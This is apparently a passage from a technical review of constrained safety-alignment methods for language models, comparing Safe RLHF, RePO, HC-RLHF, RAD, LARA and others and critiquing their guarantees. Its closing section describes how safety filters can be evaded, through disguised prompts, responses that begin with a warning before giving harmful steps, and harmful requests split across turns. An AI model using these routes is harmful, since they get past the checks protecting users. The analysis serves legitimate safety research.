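| Alpaca-7B, before training | 43.99% | 6.24 | – | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.58% | −12.50 | −0.71 | 51.16% |
| SACPO | 80.72% | −8.32 | −0.19 | 59.50% |
| RePO | 96.08% | −13.85 | +1.01 | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | 41.59% | 7.51 | – | 21.98% |
| Safe RLHF | 76.74% | −6.92 | −1.20 | 45.91% |
| SACPO | 53.73% | 4.12 | +2.90 | 24.95% |
| RePO | 91.46% | −12.43 | +0.16 | 68.60% |

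RePO produced the largest share of safe responses in every comparison, and its average reward did not fall. Safe RLHF illustrates the objection, since its average cost on Alpaca-7B was far below zero while more than 9% of its responses were unsafe. SACPO's poor result on Llama3.2-3B has a different cause, since its average cost of 4.12 exceeded even the average limit. RePO also fell short of its own goal, as the cost model still classified 4–9% of its responses as unsafe and GPT-4 judged about 30% unsafe.

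### A separate limit for each prompt

RePO uses one penalty weight for all responses. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) instead gives each training example its own penalty weight. It uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example responses without reinforcement learning. The probability of a refusal must be above one threshold for each harmful prompt and below another for each harmless prompt. The second limit prevents the model from becoming safe by refusing everything.

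The separate multipliers reduced the worst violations. On the safety task, the average constraint loss over the worst 5% of test examples was 0.09, compared with 0.31 for an average constraint and 0.32 for a fixed penalty. Tightening the average limit or raising the fixed penalty did not remove the largest violations on a task that ranked search results.

On a set of safety prompts, a separate classifier judged 96% of responses from the model with separate limits harmless, compared with 53% and 78% for two versions with average constraints. SafeDPO, which *BSO* (2026) describes as swapping any preference pair in which people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, reached 45–47%. On another set of harmful prompts, the model with separate limits refused every request, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. For methods with average constraints, win rates fell by 9% at the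 same refusal rate.

Some examples may be mislabelled or impossible to satisfy, so Hounie and colleagues also let training relax individual limits in exchange for a penalty. Smaller penalties allowed more violations, and the share of harmless responses fell to 77% and then 60%. Even the strict version only sets a minimum probability of refusal for each training prompt, so a threshold of 90%, for example, would still allow the model to answer a harmful prompt one time in ten. Hounie and colleagues do not prove a bound on violations for new prompts, although the improvement carried over to their test data.

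### More confidence in the average

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) addresses the uncertainty in estimating average cost. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains a model on part of the data with a pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. It then tests the model on held-out prompts. If a statistical upper bound on the average cost exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

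The probability that HC-RLHF returns a model over the limit is guaranteed to be at most $\delta$. This assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. In 30 trials with $\delta = 10\%$, no returned model exceeded the limit, which gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate of about 9.5%, just below $\delta$. In a separate test of five limits with one trial each, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

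A confidence bound on the average cost does not limit the cost of individual responses. Suppose 4,000 test responses have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 10. The upper bound on the average at 90% confidence is about −0.3, so the model meets a limit of zero. If the costs are normally distributed, about 48% of the responses still have costs above zero.

HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on rankings, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses. Rankings determine differences in cost between responses to the same prompt, but adding 10 to every cost would leave the fit unchanged. A cost limit of zero therefore may not separate harmless responses from harmful ones.

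### A fixed penalty on the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[C] - d\big).$$

This formula resembles RePO's, but it averages the costs before discarding negative values, while RePO discards them first. For costs of −10 and 5 and a limit of zero, the average is −2.5, so this formula gives no penalty.

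Certifiable Safe RLHF uses costs between 0 and 1, which cannot be negative, so it permits harm in the same way as an ordinary budget. Pandit and colleagues state that their objective enforces safety on average, not for each sample. They argue that a limit on every sample would require controlling the worst possible response, which makes training brittle.

Under the theorem in Certifiable Safe RLHF, an optimal policy exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ if the penalty weight $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. If rewards can be negative, two policies can differ by up to $2R_{\max}$, so the minimum $\lambda$ doubles. The experiments used a moderate $\lambda$ chosen by trial, without reference to $R_{\max}$, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover the trained model. In human comparisons with Safe RLHF, Certifiable Safe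 RLHF had a win rate of 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness.

### The whole cost distribution

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the entire distribution of costs with that of a reference model. The ideal condition is *stochastic dominance*, under which the new model has a cost no higher than the reference model's at every percentile. Their method, RAD, uses a relaxed version:

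$$\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\ Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)\,dq \ge \kappa,$$

where $Q(q)$ is the cost that a fraction $q$ of responses do not exceed. Giving more weight to high percentiles directs the training toward the tail, and one choice of weights corresponds to CVaR.

The relaxed constraint counts improvements but ignores percentiles where the new model is worse. If every reference response costs 0, a new model could cost −20 on half its responses and 100 on the other half. The integral is 10, enough to meet the limit of $\kappa = 10$ used in the experiments, but the average cost has risen to 40. Chittepu and colleagues' proof that the average or CVaR falls by at least $\kappa$ covers only the case where no percentile that counts gets worse. They report that any worsening typically shrinks toward zero during training.

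In their tests, 93% of Safe RLHF's responses were safe according to the cost model. The RAD versions ranged from 88% to 97%, with the CVaR version highest. The CVaR version also had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and was less helpful, as expected when a method concentrates on the tail of the cost distribution. Even full dominance would guarantee safety only relative to the reference model, and 45% of that model's responses were unsafe.

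### Choosing among finished responses

Some methods leave the trained model unchanged and select its responses as it runs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents LARA, which uses a small set of prompts to find the weight $\lambda$ at which the average cost just meets the limit. In LARA's simplest use, the model writes several responses and the system returns the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$.

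This procedure can return a harmful response when a harmless one is available. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the value for one of the models in the experiments, a response with reward 10 and cost 5 scores 7, while one with reward 6 and cost −1 scores 6.6. The system returns the first because the weight controls the average cost over many prompts.

LARA's theory covers the selection of complete responses. Using the same score to choose each token is only a heuristic, as Chittepu and colleagues say. In their experiments, smaller weights violated the average limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Safe RLHF still had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, but it requires retraining the model.

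The table compares the constraints by whether low costs on some responses can make up for high costs on others.

| Method | What it limits or penalizes | Can low costs offset high ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Average cost | Yes |
| HC-RLHF | Average cost, with a stated confidence | Yes |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Average cost, through a fixed penalty | Yes |
| LARA | Average cost of the selected responses | Yes |
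| RAD | Improvement in the cost distribution over a reference model | Yes, in the relaxed form |
| Separate limits | Refusal probability for each training prompt | No |
| RePO | Average of the positive costs only | No |

### Why a guarantee for every response is hard

Training alone cannot normally guarantee that every response meets a strict limit. Without further restrictions, a language model, like other neural-network policies, gives even harmful responses some probability. A developer also cannot check every possible response in advance, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than $10^{447}$ responses of 100 tokens. Peng and colleagues reject projection onto the set of safe responses because there are too many possible responses and the cost model provides no explicit formula for that set.

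A developer can instead check each finished response and replace it with a refusal if its cost is positive, which is action replacement with a fixed fallback. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) also aims for almost-sure safety while the model runs. But any such guarantee covers the measured cost, not the actual harm.

The measured cost can be wrong. In Safe RLHF, annotators agreed on safety only about two thirds of the time, and a cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified about 86% of test responses correctly. Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to keywords, for example rejecting a harmless answer to a novelist that mentioned lock picking. They also point out that five responses to one prompt provide ten pairwise rankings but only five safety labels, so the rankings can outweigh the labels and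 push a harmless response's cost above zero.

Their own cost model, which was trained only on labels, matched human judgments more often. But of the 898 responses it classified as safe out of 1,000, human experts judged 56 unsafe. A filter using this cost model would have let all 56 through. Users who disguise harmful requests can raise the error rate, because their prompts may differ from those used to train and test the cost model.

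A verified action mask also needs a model of everything that could follow an action. No such model exists for the consequences of text, which depend on who reads it and what they do next. Pandit and colleagues avoid having to judge intent by labelling any response that could be used maliciously as unsafe, but this also rules out information that most readers would use harmlessly.

Checking only part of a response is unreliable too. In one of their examples, a Safe RLHF model's response began with a warning that money laundering is illegal and then explained how to do it. The response would have passed a check after the first sentence. The same problem can arise across a conversation. Dai and colleagues trained Safe RLHF only on single exchanges, and a user could split a harmful request into several questions whose answers each look harmless.
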